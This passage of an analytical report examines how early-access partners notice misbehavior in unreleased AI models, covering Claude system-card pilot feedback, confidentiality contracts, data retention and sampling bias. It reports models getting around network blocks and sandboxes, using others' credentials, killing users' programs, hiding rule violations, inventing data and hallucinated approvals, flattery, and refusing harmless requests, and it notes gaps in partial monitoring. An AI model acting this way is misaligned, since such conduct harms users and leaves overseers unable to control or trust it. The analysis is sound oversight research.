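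The company then moved partway back toward them. In October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The same month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI later added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. According to its release notes, quoted by TestDevLab, users had found ChatGPT "either overly friendly or too impersonal".

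OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and users who still preferred it protested again. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure supports the decision if every user counts equally, but it doesn't measure how much the loss mattered to those users. An average satisfaction score from a pilot has the same limitation.

### Which faults enthusiasts catch

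Both views of early users are right about some faults. Enthusiasts are good at noticing anything that interrupts their work and any sudden change from a version they know well. They will also provoke a model on purpose if they suspect a fault, as the soggy cereal question shows. Their complaints about crashes, deleted files or ignored instructions are probably a better guide than the general public's, provided somebody reads them carefully.

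Early-access testers are more likely to overlook faults that they can work around, that grow slowly, or that are pleasant. High ratings are especially weak evidence about pleasant faults, as with Bing Chat, whose testers rated its search answers highly while its long conversations went wrong. Detailed comments are better evidence, but they still depend on the tester seeing the behavior as a problem.

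Professional testers can be affected by this too. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside red teamers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT, which sighed and paused for breath. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the testers began to thank the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. A feedback form limited to problems would probably not have recorded this.

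## What partners report during pilots

Early-access partners mostly tell a developer how capable a new model is and how well it works in their products. They also report some behavioral problems, usually ones that interfere with a task. The best evidence comes from four system cards that Anthropic published in 2026, each covering feedback from staff and outside partners on the same model. Other developers' partners may report different things.

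### Feedback on four Claude models

The table gives the main themes for each model.

| Model | Staff reports and monitoring of staff use | Partners' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hundreds of observations, including reckless shortcuts and use of other people's credentials | Mostly capability and usability, plus unwanted resourcefulness and unexpected switches of language |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions | No serious incidents |
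| Claude Sonnet 5 | Refusing harmless requests, excessive hedging, a cooler tone, rare attempts to get past a network block | Agreed about refusals and tone, and added hallucinations and overeager workarounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | Overconfident claims, invented data, condescension, rare attempts to get around restrictions | Agreed about overconfidence and invented data, and added overthinking and incomplete work |

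Before releasing Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked its staff several times for examples of concerning or surprising behavior and collected other comments informally. Staff saw the model take drastic steps to finish a task, such as shutting down all of a user's running programs because one seemed to be broken. In the outside pilot, a small set of customers tested earlier versions of the model.

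The customers who complained about resourcefulness were describing, in milder terms, roughly the same behavior that worried the staff. After early anecdotal reports of this behavior, Anthropic wrote new tests for it. In tasks where the model operates software through the screen, Opus 4.6 worked around obstacles without permission more often than earlier models did, even when its instructions discouraged this. The customers had therefore noticed a real fault, although "resourceful" can also be praise.

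Feedback on Sonnet 5, from June, is some evidence that business users notice a model's tone. Partners agreed with Anthropic staff that the model was cooler than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who had used Sonnet 4.6 for months would have had a good basis for comparison. Anthropic wrote that alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, was not a major theme for either group.

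The partners' reports of workarounds matter more for safety. Partners said that when they deliberately withheld a tool or resource, the model sometimes looked for another way to do the job. Anthropic separately monitored the model and found a few attempts to get past a network block during tests, some of them successful. Staff had not used Sonnet 5 much outside formal tests, so monitoring revealed less than usual about its behavior in real work, which made the partners' reports more valuable.

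Anthropic's automated tests suggested that Sonnet 5 hallucinated less than Sonnet 4.6 and was less likely to probe the limits of its computing environment. Partners still complained about both behaviors. These findings are compatible, since a fault can become rarer and still annoy the people who encounter it. However, Anthropic acknowledged that some of the pilot feedback did not match its measurements.

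Partners reported behavior close to dishonesty in Opus 5. Like staff, they found that the model made confident claims, sometimes from data it had invented, and later retracted them. Businesses have good reason to notice invented data, because it can ruin their work. Anthropic also found confident answers that the model's own reasoning did not support when it reviewed the model's training.

Only staff are on record as finding Opus 5 condescending. Their complaints were mainly about earlier snapshots, which partners may not have used. Partners may also have tolerated the tone or never noticed it.

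Partners have reported behavioral problems in other Claude models too. Pilot users of Fable 5, inside and outside Anthropic, said it occasionally hallucinated a user's approval for a risky action. A partner also found an incident in the later Fable 5.1.

All these summaries share a weakness as data. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic picked out the comments about alignment and character and grouped them into themes, without saying how many people raised each one. "Occasional hallucinations" could come from one engineer or from every company in the pilot. The themes show that partners can notice a kind of problem, but not what share of cases they report.

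### Whether partners missed the problems in Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview has the largest gap between what happened inside Anthropic and what partners reported. In the significant internal incidents, the model typically got around restrictions to finish a task, exposed internal material or disrupted other people's work. In rare cases, it tried to hide that it had broken a rule. According to Anthropic, partners in the small outside pilot reported no serious incidents and raised no alignment concerns that staff had not also raised.

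How much the partners used the model determines whether it is reasonable to conclude that they overlooked such incidents or kept quiet about them.

Suppose staff had 36 incidents, and partners were equally likely to have one per hour of use. The expected number among partners, m, is then 36 times the ratio of partner hours to staff hours. If incidents are rare and independent, the chance that partners have none is about e⁻ᵐ. If partners report only half of their incidents, the chance of receiving no reports is about e⁻ᵐᐟ².

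| Partners' use as a share of staff use | Expected incidents (m) | Chance of no incidents | Chance of no reports, if partners report half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.36 | 70% | 84% |
| 5% | 1.8 | 17% | 41% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 3% | 17% |

If partners used the model 1% as much as staff did, they would most likely have had no incidents to report. If they used it 10% as much and reported every incident, it would be surprising to see no reports at all. A lack of reports alone can't show whether partners had no incidents or didn't report the ones they had. In the table, the chance of no reports is 17% if partners used the model 5% as much as staff and reported every incident, and also 17% if they used it 10% as much and reported half.

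Anthropic said staff used Mythos Preview widely and the outside pilot was small, which makes a low ratio more likely. Some kinds of misbehavior were also too rare for a small pilot to detect reliably. Monitoring found clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. At exactly that rate, testers would need about 1.5 million completions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

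The assumption that both groups' use was equally risky may also be wrong. Nearly all the significant incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved earlier versions of the model. The difference in versions may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because Anthropic shared some earlier versions with outside users.

The incidents also tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers. A partner that let the model work only in an isolated copy of its code would have given it few opportunities to disrupt a colleague's work. Other kinds of use could be riskier than the staff's, and Anthropic warned that attempts to hide rule violations might be more common where the opportunity is more obvious.

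Staff had a further advantage because Anthropic looked for incidents that nobody had reported. Comparing partners' reports with everything Anthropic learned from staff reports and monitoring makes partners look less observant than they may be, so a fair test would use only the reports that staff volunteered.

Anthropic's specialists also missed the most serious problems during their 24-hour review, and found them only later, during monitored use. Anthropic explained that the worst behavior was rare, very long sessions were difficult to simulate, and restricting access to a small group reduced the variety of situations the model encountered. The short deadline also encouraged reviewers to concentrate on blatant failures. Most of these limits would apply to a brief pilot with a few companies, however careful its participants were.

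When Anthropic gave the final model to its outside users, it urged them not to use it where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. This advice was sensible, but like the precautions in the Chrome pilot, it limits what partners can show about the most dangerous situations.

The Mythos Preview case is good evidence that a small pilot can produce no reports about a model that has caused serious incidents elsewhere, though it only weakly supports the idea that partners overlook problems.

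The comparison also provides little evidence about the public, because the staff's work was mostly technical too. They used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, largely for ordinary engineering. Anthropic found that frequent problems in conversations from its consumer app included inflated praise for users' work and the gradual loss of ethical limits in long conversations. Neither was among the main problems that staff or partners reported with Opus 4.6. Even if partners had noticed everything that staff noticed, both groups could still have missed problems like these.

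### What partners test

Partners' and staff's reports differ partly because the two groups are trying to find out different things. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four companies tested Opus 4.6, which they had only days before the public did. The companies wanted to know what it did well, where it failed, and whether they could offer it to their own customers on launch day.

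Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, asked experienced lawyers to try the model and ran its own test of legal work, on which the model scored 90.2%. Bolt.new, which builds apps from written descriptions, used automated tests of build quality, bug fixing, understanding of a codebase and visual design. Neither company had a particular reason to test how the model handles personal conversations.

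Partners' less formal testing could have caught more. Engineers at Lovable, another company that helps people build apps, did their own "vibe checks" by making things with the model. Bolt.new's testers avoided sharing impressions early so they wouldn't influence one another. If several of them independently mentioned the same odd tone, the developer could be fairly confident that it was more than one person's taste.

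A tester can see a possible problem as a strength. For example, Paulo Arruda, an engineer at the online-store company Shopify, asked Opus 4.6 to move something on a page into a menu. It did so and also added many details he had not requested. Arruda was delighted and said the model had anticipated his next request.

A model that adds unrequested details to a page is going beyond its instructions, as is one that uses someone else's credentials. Adding details is much less serious, and Arruda was right to be pleased if they were good. But as with flattery, someone who likes the result is unlikely to report the behavior.

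Ben Lafferty, another Shopify engineer, said this was one of the first early-access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, made hundreds of observations about snapshots of the same model. Lafferty was talking about his own work, which included porting a large code library to another programming language, and the model may have done that work very well.

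Partners sometimes test a model's behavior in a form that matters to their business. In one task in Cursor's benchmark, the prompt misidentifies which part of a program is broken. According to Anthropic's profile of the company, the task shows whether the model challenges the user's assumption or follows it into a dead end. This is in effect a test of sycophancy in programming. A model that passes can correct an engineer about a bug, but it may still agree with an upset person's account of an argument, where there is no program to run and no clear right answer.

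*We had to build new evals for Fable*, by the data-analysis company Hex, says that Anthropic asked for the company's opinions on Claude Fable 5. In its own tests, Hex found that the model did slightly worse on some easier tasks at its maximum effort setting, because it sometimes second-guessed itself too much. Partners later made a similar complaint about Opus 5.

Hex's tests also reward a kind of honesty. In one test, the data contained amounts in cents that looked like dollars. An earlier Claude model invented an explanation for the strange figures and reported them unchanged, while Fable 5 checked them against other data and avoided the error. Hex treated this as a difference in analytical skill, but it would also affect the trust of a customer who had relied on the false explanation.

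Capability testing can also reveal problems in a model's behavior. Partners are likely to catch dishonesty that produces a wrong number in a report, but much less likely to catch dishonesty that doesn't affect the work they check.

### Who reads the transcripts

Testers can report only what they notice, and nobody reads every action of a model that works for hours. During the Opus 4.6 pilot, Anthropic used another Claude model to check about 10% of the new model's actions in staff coding sessions. At that rate, even a monitor that made no mistakes would miss about nine in ten single-action incidents. With ten such incidents, it would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

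Monitoring is good at revealing that a type of misbehavior exists if it happens more than a few times. Without monitoring or a careful reader, even a repeated fault can go unnoticed if the finished work looks right.

This is more likely when partners trust a model to work alone. According to Anthropic, Silas Alberti of Cognition said Fable 5 was the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. An engineer who finds working code in the morning may never learn that the model got around a restriction to produce it.

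Partners read transcripts when something makes them suspicious. Fable 5 scored so well on Cursor's hardest tasks that Cursor's team wondered whether it was cheating. They read its reasoning and concluded that it was solving problems that earlier models could not. The check was sensible, though it may have come after the launch. A model that cheated just enough to get an ordinary score would have been less likely to prompt such a check.

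Cursor's Nate Schmidt also studies what makes developers switch to another model partway through a task. A switch can be useful evidence when nobody writes a complaint, but it doesn't show whether the developer left because the model was dishonest, slow or annoying. Someone still has to look at what happened before the switch.

Business customers may not want the developer to look at their data. In Anthropic's *Securing the frontier*, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says it would prefer Anthropic to keep none of its data. It accepts that Anthropic must see some requests to find a safety filter's mistakes, as long as people review only the most serious cases.

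With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all business traffic to and from its most capable models for 30 days. It said it would use the data only for safety, to detect new kinds of attack and to find harmless requests that its filters had blocked. Because those searches focus on misuse and the filters, they would not necessarily catch false claims of finished work in a model's replies to honest customers.

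A developer can also understate the problems partners report when it summarizes them. Before publishing the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft with internal discussions. Mythos 5 concluded that the section on pilot reports understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then retracted them. Internal measurements on pilot traffic had suggested that Opus 5 was doing this more than usual.

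Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and revised the card, but did not specify what it changed in that section. Mythos Preview similarly reviewed the Sonnet 5 card. It found that one passage was somewhat gentler than the internal account and that the draft did not fully cover a pattern of the model taking shortcuts around approvals.

Both reviews came from Anthropic's own models, so they are not independent. They do show that readers of a system card get a summary of a summary. If the published feedback looks bland, the partners' original comments may have been blunter.

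### Business ties

Early-access partners are often customers that have built products on a developer's models. Yusuke Kaji of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, has tested Claude models since September 2024, and Rakuten uses Claude for features that reach millions of its customers, according to Anthropic. Years of practice probably make Kaji a better tester, but they also mean his company has invested a lot in the models he is judging.

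Partners benefit from the launch too, and a company that is about to sell a model has an interest in making it sound good. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Hex published its test results and announced that its customers would get the model that week. Databricks, a data company that offers Fable 5 on its platform, told customers that early testers had succeeded in solving complex problems, finding bugs and delegating work to other agents.

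The same interest gives partners a reason to be frank in private. Hex's customers will complain to Hex if it offers them a model that invents data. Cursor supports all the major models alongside its own, so it can also steer its users toward a competitor if Claude disappoints them. Anthropic says that early testers' criticism influences which version of a model it releases, so partners can benefit from reporting problems.

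Business ties therefore probably distort what partners say in public more than what they tell the developer. The effect on private reports may also depend on the type of fault. A partner with a launch date will quickly report anything that could embarrass it in front of customers, but it has less reason to document an odd remark from the model that customers would never see.

### Customer statements at the launch of Fable 5

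Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 included what it called a selection of early customers' comments, and described some companies' results elsewhere. Agentic Up's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a developer's blog post, collected statements from several companies at launch. The post is unreliable on details, giving two different lengths for the same Stripe project, so it is more useful for what the companies discussed than for their exact words. StartupTalky gives similar accounts of what Stripe, Cursor and Replit said.

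The table sorts these statements and results by their main subject. Hex's entry comes from its own post.

| Main subject | Companies |
|---|---|
| Speed or efficiency of software work | Stripe, Replit |
| Long or difficult coding tasks | Cursor, GitHub |
| Coding and prototyping more generally | Figma |
| Financial or trading analysis | Hebbia, IMC |
| Data analysis | Hex |
| Behavioral problems | None as the main subject |

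GitHub came closest to discussing behavior when it praised the model's autonomy and reliability. In a launch statement, "reliability" may mean only that the code usually runs, though it could also include following instructions and reporting truthfully on finished work.

Anthropic chose which comments to publish in an announcement meant to attract customers, so the table can't show that partners care only about capability. Even if half of the partners had complained about hallucinated approvals, the published comments could have looked the same.

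The system card for the same model includes a summary of pilot feedback, which lists problems missing from the statements chosen for the launch, including the hallucinated approvals and the complex tasks that the model abandoned early. Anthropic combined comments from staff and outside users in this summary, so readers can't tell whether any company quoted at the launch was among those that complained. But outside users did raise problems of this kind.

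Testers who published their own comments were more willing to mention faults. Hex mentioned the model's overthinking in a post that otherwise praised it. According to Agentic Up, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called Fable 5 a major advance but thought its safety filters were "a little too trigger happy for launch". Both complaints are about how well the model works for its users, not about deception or reckless action.

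## How confidentiality terms limit what is reported

An early-access partner that sees a model misbehave can tell the developer, other partners or the public, and the developer can also tell the public. Under a strict confidentiality agreement, the partner can usually still tell the developer everything but may not be free to tell anyone else. The developer may therefore know about a fault that the public and other partners never hear about.

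Developers' published contracts put almost no limit on what partners may tell the developer. But the contracts don't require partners to report a model's bad behavior, and they can make it legally risky for partners to tell anyone else about it.

### The published terms

Contracts for unreleased models are mostly private, so the best available guide is the standard terms that developers publish for business customers and preview programs. A partner's contract may be stricter. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide for additional terms that customers must accept before joining a restricted program, and Google Cloud's agreement for early testers allows extra terms for each product.

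The table covers these sources:

- Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*
- the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025
- Google's agreement for early testers
- Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*
- Microsoft's terms for early previews on Azure, its cloud service

A newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Some clauses may therefore have changed.

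| Terms | Feedback to the developer | Telling others | Developer's use of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business customers | Optional | Each side must protect the other's confidential information | No training on them |
| OpenAI, business customers | Optional | As above, and neither side may make public statements about the relationship without written permission | No use to improve products unless the customer agrees |
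| Google, early testers | Optional | Test data and feedback count as confidential | Google may use them to improve its products |
| Google, generative AI previews | No separate rule | Testers may not show output to third parties, with many exceptions | No separate rule |
| Microsoft, early Azure previews | One of the permitted purposes of access | Testers may not provide, share or publish the preview | No separate rule |

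Confidential information usually means anything a company marks as confidential or that the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential. The flaws of an unreleased model would probably qualify. The duty of confidentiality generally ends for information that becomes public through no fault of the recipient, so a tester can talk about a model's existence after launch. A flaw that appeared only in an early snapshot may still be confidential, because nobody has published it.

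The duty of confidentiality can last a long time. Google's agreement for early testers ends for each product when it is generally released, but the confidentiality clause remains in force. Microsoft's preview terms for its server operating systems, which are not AI products, treat private previews as confidential for five years.

Partners own the model's output under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, and the conversations count as the partner's confidential information. A partner could therefore argue that it is free to publish a strange reply, but naming the unreleased model that produced it would reveal something about the developer's product. The same clause generally prevents the developer from publishing a partner's conversation without permission.

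Google has the most direct limit on publishing results, because it forbids testers to disclose a preview model's output to a third party without Google's written permission. But on Google's platform for building agents, the ban does not apply to Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than a dozen other named models and products, or any paid generative AI preview. Where the restrictions do apply, testers also may not use the product for commercial or production work, so they can't try it on their own customers, which also widens the exposure gap.

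Microsoft's ban on sharing a preview is less clear. It plainly forbids giving someone else access, but a tester would have to ask a lawyer whether it also forbids describing one odd reply.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all require customers to report unauthorized access promptly. None of the standard terms in the table similarly requires customers to report what the model itself does. Under these terms, a partner that caught the model inventing data could stop using it without telling the developer.

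Anthropic also asks customers to consider in good faith any request for a public quote from an executive or for joint marketing, and it may name them as customers unless they opt out. These terms don't forbid criticism, but Anthropic will help a satisfied customer speak publicly, while a dissatisfied one has to work out what the confidentiality clause allows.

Lawsuits can make a product's faults public, but these contracts make that less likely. Anthropic limits its liability for a beta service to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is less, and OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Both companies require arbitration for most disputes, and arbitration is usually private.

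People who use a released product are much freer to talk about it. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, which still refers to GPT-3, generally allows users to post output on social media and welcomes research on the company's models. It asks researchers to report safety problems to OpenAI immediately, but doesn't require them to wait for a fix before publishing. The beta clause in OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, limits OpenAI's promises to testers but adds no confidentiality requirement. Opt-in testers can therefore often complain in public, as Bing Chat testers did in 2023. Confidentiality terms mainly affect invited partners, who see a model earlier.

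### The Sora protest

The best-known public dispute over such terms involved Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In 2024, OpenAI gave several hundred artists and filmmakers early access to it. On November 26, a group of them published an open letter and posted a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with Sora through the group's access.

The artists complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They thought the program was more about publicity than creative work or criticism, and they objected to testing a product without pay for a company valued at about $150 billion. They said they were not against using AI in art.

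OpenAI shut off access for all the artists within about three hours. A spokesperson said that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool, and that hundreds of artists had helped shape Sora's features and safeguards. According to the company, artists only had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details while it was in development.

Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could leave artists free to say nothing while controlling what they showed to others. The letter didn't accuse OpenAI of hiding a particular dangerous fault, so the episode is weak evidence that confidentiality suppresses safety reports. It is better evidence about the incentives testers face. An artist who got a disturbing video from an innocent request would have needed OpenAI's approval to share it, even though the video would embarrass the company. And because OpenAI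 suspended everyone's access, a tester thinking of going public has to consider that others may lose theirs too.

### Conversations the developer cannot read

A developer doesn't have to rely on customers' reports if it can read their prompts and the model's replies, but customers' own confidentiality requirements often prevent this. Many have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep these exchanges. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI may keep data from its API for up to 30 days and offers zero retention for qualifying uses.

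Suppose a developer's automated monitor catches 90% of the cases in the conversations it can read, and partners independently report 10% of all cases.

| Share of conversations the developer can read | Share of cases it learns about |
|---|---|
| All | 91% |
| Half | About 50% |
| None | 10% |

A developer with no access depends entirely on partners. Even when a partner reports something, the developer may not be able to tell whether the model, the partner's instructions or other software caused it. Microsoft had this difficulty with the Windows update that deleted files.

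Customers can also use a model through another company's cloud. Anthropic's technology for serving Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds does not normally give the company access to customers' conversations, so a cloud customer could have thousands of strange conversations that Anthropic could not examine.

Anthropic overrides these limits for its Covered Models, which it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models released since June 2026. The 30-day storage that began with Fable 5 applies to all of them by default, even if a customer had previously negotiated zero retention. AWS's *Data retention* says that Amazon's cloud would block requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless customers turned on data sharing.

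Retaining conversations makes more of them visible but can drive customers away. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms. A bank or hospital that stays away for this reason adds to the exposure gap rather than the reporting gap, because it has no conversations with the model to report.

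In 2024, Google made a similar trade-off in its program for trusted testers of its Gemini cloud tools. Google Cloud could use testers' prompts and the model's replies to diagnose faults, but it told testers not to enter sensitive confidential information or personal data. Testers who followed this rule typed nothing very private into the conversations Google could read.

Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a new arrangement that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks, and send any warnings to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to review them. Customers wanted this partly because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports.

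The arrangement is reasonable for catching a thief who has taken over a company's account, since the company's own security team can deal with that. It is much less useful for finding behavioral problems in the model because, like Anthropic's own searches of stored traffic, it focuses on misuse. If it did flag a behavioral problem, the warning would go to the customer, and Anthropic would learn of it only if the customer chose to pass it on.

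Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. Anthropic doesn't extend this exception to the Mythos models, which are available only to approved partners. So Anthropic normally keeps conversations with models in limited release, the closest published parallel to a pilot.

### The incident with Claude Fable 5.1

The clearest documented case of a partner's report is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1. A partner tested a near-final version and the final version of the model in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. In one of thousands of trials, the model read files outside the sandbox.

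The partner then searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test. The partner considered the incident borderline rather than a severe security breach, and fixed the weakness in its sandbox. Anthropic rated the severity low because the models hadn't tried to hide what they did, had changed nothing outside the test, and didn't seem to be searching for weaknesses.

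Anthropic received the report and acknowledged that outsiders had caught something its own tests had missed. This is good evidence that confidentiality doesn't necessarily stop partners from telling a developer about a fault. But the partner seems to have noticed the behavior in Fable 5 only after seeing it in Fable 5.1 and looking back through the records it had kept.

The case also shows how much testing it can take to see a rare behavior. Suppose the partner saw it once in 3,000 trials, which would fit the description. At that rate, a partner that ran only 100 trials would have had about a 3% chance of seeing it. The true rate is very uncertain, because a single case in 3,000 trials is statistically compatible with anything from about one in 540 to one in 120,000. All these trials also used one test environment with a particular weakness, so they provide little evidence of how often the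 model would do this elsewhere.

Anthropic left some details of concerning behavior out of the card. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft, as it had with the Opus 5 card. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate and unusually candid, but pointed out that Anthropic had internally grouped the sandbox incident with two other observations of resourceful but concerning behavior. The card covered those two only in aggregate.

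Anthropic replied that both observations came from external partners and that it needed a third party's approval to describe them. It considered both less concerning than the sandbox incident. It did not say whose approval it needed or whether it had asked for it.

Readers can't check Anthropic's judgment that the two observations were milder. That judgment may well be right, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to describe the most serious of the three and hide two lesser ones. But the public learned about the other two because Anthropic commissioned a review of its draft and published the result. Without that review, the card would have looked complete to outsiders.

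These three observations are far too few to estimate how much developers withhold in general. They do show that a developer can learn of a problem from a partner and not disclose it for contractual reasons, even when the developer says it prefers to be transparent.

### How much the terms change reporting

No study seems to measure how confidentiality affects what partners report. The published contracts show what partners may do, but not what they would have done under different terms. Most developers don't publish how many reports they received from partners, how many they left out of a system card, or why.

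Partners might not complain publicly about a model even if their contracts expressly allowed them to publish. They mostly test capability, so they may never see a problem such as flattery, or they may see it and keep quiet to stay on good terms with a supplier.

To test how confidentiality terms affect reporting, a developer could give the same model to similar partners and let a randomly chosen half publish after a fixed delay. The developer would then compare how many problems each group reported to it and how many each made public, and check both against the cases it found by monitoring. Comparing a confidential pilot with an open preview wouldn't isolate the effect of the terms, because the users differ in many other ways.

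Strict confidentiality terms could make partners' reports to the developer more or less informative. Partners who are free to publish might look harder for faults, or they might tell the developer less because they want to save a good finding for their own report. Partners under strict terms might be franker with the developer if they were confident their remarks wouldn't appear in a system card.

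### The case for confidentiality

Partners may report more frankly when their reports are confidential, which is one of the best arguments for secrecy. A useful report of a fault often includes the partner's code, its customers' data or an embarrassing account of what its staff allowed the model to do. A law firm can't send a developer a client's documents unless it trusts the developer to protect them. Developers have secrets too, and might give partners a model later, or not at all, if any partner could publish its weaknesses the next day.

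Secrecy also gives people time to fix an exploitable fault. In the Fable 5.1 case, the partner had repaired its sandbox by the time Anthropic described the incident. Publishing before the repair could have shown others how to get into the partner's systems.

The need for time to fix a fault supports delaying a report, not withholding it permanently, and the strength of this argument depends on the fault. An attacker gains little from learning that a model flatters people or handles distress badly, while the people who use the model could benefit from knowing right away. The argument for delay is therefore weakest for many of the problems that partner pilots are most likely to miss.

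A developer could usually protect customers' data and still describe what the model did, by not naming the partner or quoting the conversation. This won't always work, since a description of an unusual test may identify the only company that runs it.

### Protecting people who report faults

Software companies have long used coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a security flaw tells the company privately and publishes after the company has had time to respond. Researchers have proposed extending this practice to AI models.

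In 2024, a group of researchers called for two safe harbors, under which developers would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and not to suspend their accounts for doing so. The group started from the US Justice Department's 2022 definition of good-faith security research, which requires people to avoid causing harm and to use what they learn mainly to improve security. It extended that definition to tests that deliberately provoke behavior a company's usage policy normally forbids.

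Another proposal, from 2025, was to create a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a center that would pass reports to every developer whose models might be affected. This would help reports get from one partner to others, which current contracts handle worst. If several companies have built products on the same model, a fault that one of them discovers may already be affecting the rest. A shared center could warn them without naming the company that found the fault.

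Since 2025, developers have taken up parts of these ideas. OpenAI has a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of meaningful abuse and safety risks even if they are not security vulnerabilities. Its scope is broader than that of OpenAI's commitment to publish records in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws, which covers technical security vulnerabilities that outsiders report (OpenAI, 2025). According to SecurityBrief US, the safety program excludes ways around content rules that have no clear safety or abuse impact, such as tricks that only make a model use rude language. A single overly flattering reply would probably not qualify, although a pattern of flattery can do more harm than many technical flaws.

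A bounty also mainly encourages people to report what they find to the developer, which partners under contract can already do. It doesn't by itself release them from their confidentiality terms or commit the developer to publishing those findings.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does more to protect publication. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules when they test released models and publish the results. A developer may delay publication by no more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase a serious risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code. It is unclear whether a business customer that finds a fault during a pilot would count as an evaluator and be protected.

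Developers could put a similar time limit in their pilot contracts. A partner would report a fault privately, the developer would have 30 business days to fix it or ask for more time, and the partner could then publish a description that left out trade secrets. If even that description could not be published, the developer could state in the system card how many partner observations it had withheld and how serious it thought they were, as Anthropic eventually did for two observations.

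## Recruiting missing users and reweighting testers' results

If a pilot's testers differ from the public, the developer can recruit the people who are missing or adjust the results statistically. Adjustment is much cheaper, but it works only for groups the pilot already includes in reasonable numbers. Admitting more testers of the same kind is the easiest option, but it barely helps.

### Why more volunteers don't help

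In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* received over two million replies to a mail-in poll on the presidential election but predicted the wrong winner. *Forecasting with nonrepresentative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2013) says that pollsters adopted representative samples largely because of this mistake.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly how such a large sample can go wrong. Meng's identity gives the error of a sample's average, meaning how far it is from the average for the whole population:

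error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

- ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and having the outcome of interest. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is zero if people with the outcome are exactly as likely to be in the sample as everyone else.
- f is the fraction of the population in the sample. The middle term shrinks to zero as the sample grows to include everyone.
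- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much people differ. If everyone were the same, a sample of one would do.

Each user gets a 1 if they are in the sample and a 0 if they are not. The sample average differs from the population average by the covariance between that number and the outcome, divided by f. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and σ, and dividing by f gives the three terms above. Because this is only algebra, the identity holds however people came to be in the sample, as long as the recorded answers are true.

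Suppose a product has 100 million users and one million volunteer to test a new model, so f is 0.01 and the middle term is √99, or about 9.95. Suppose also that half of all users would like the model, which makes σ 0.5. If the correlation between volunteering and liking the model is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, and 52.5% of the volunteers will like it. At that correlation, 1.05% of the people who would like the model volunteer, compared with 0.95% of the others. That difference would be hard to notice, but the error it produces is about 25 times the usual margin of error for a random sample of one million.

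The effective sample size is the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate answer, judged by the average squared error. It is approximately

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

which here is 1/99 × 40,000, or about 404. A second million volunteers with the same correlation would raise it only to about 816. Halving the correlation would raise it to about 1,600 without adding anyone.

The example's correlation is realistic. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for people who told a 2016 survey that they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible US voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. This effective sample size matches the one in the invented example because it depends on the fraction of the population in the sample, not the number of people.

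For a rare problem, even a tiny correlation between volunteering and being affected can hide the problem completely. Suppose a problem affects one user in 5,000 and none of those users volunteers. With 1% of users in the sample, the correlation is about −0.0014, the most negative it can be. By average squared error, the million volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 5,000 random users. Even that comparison overstates the volunteers' usefulness, because a random sample of 5,000 would have a 63% chance of including someone affected, while the volunteer sample includes no one affected.

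Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, since everyone in the sample volunteered. Meng suggests using correlations from one election as a guide to the next. A developer could similarly compare the results of earlier pilots with the rates it measured after release.

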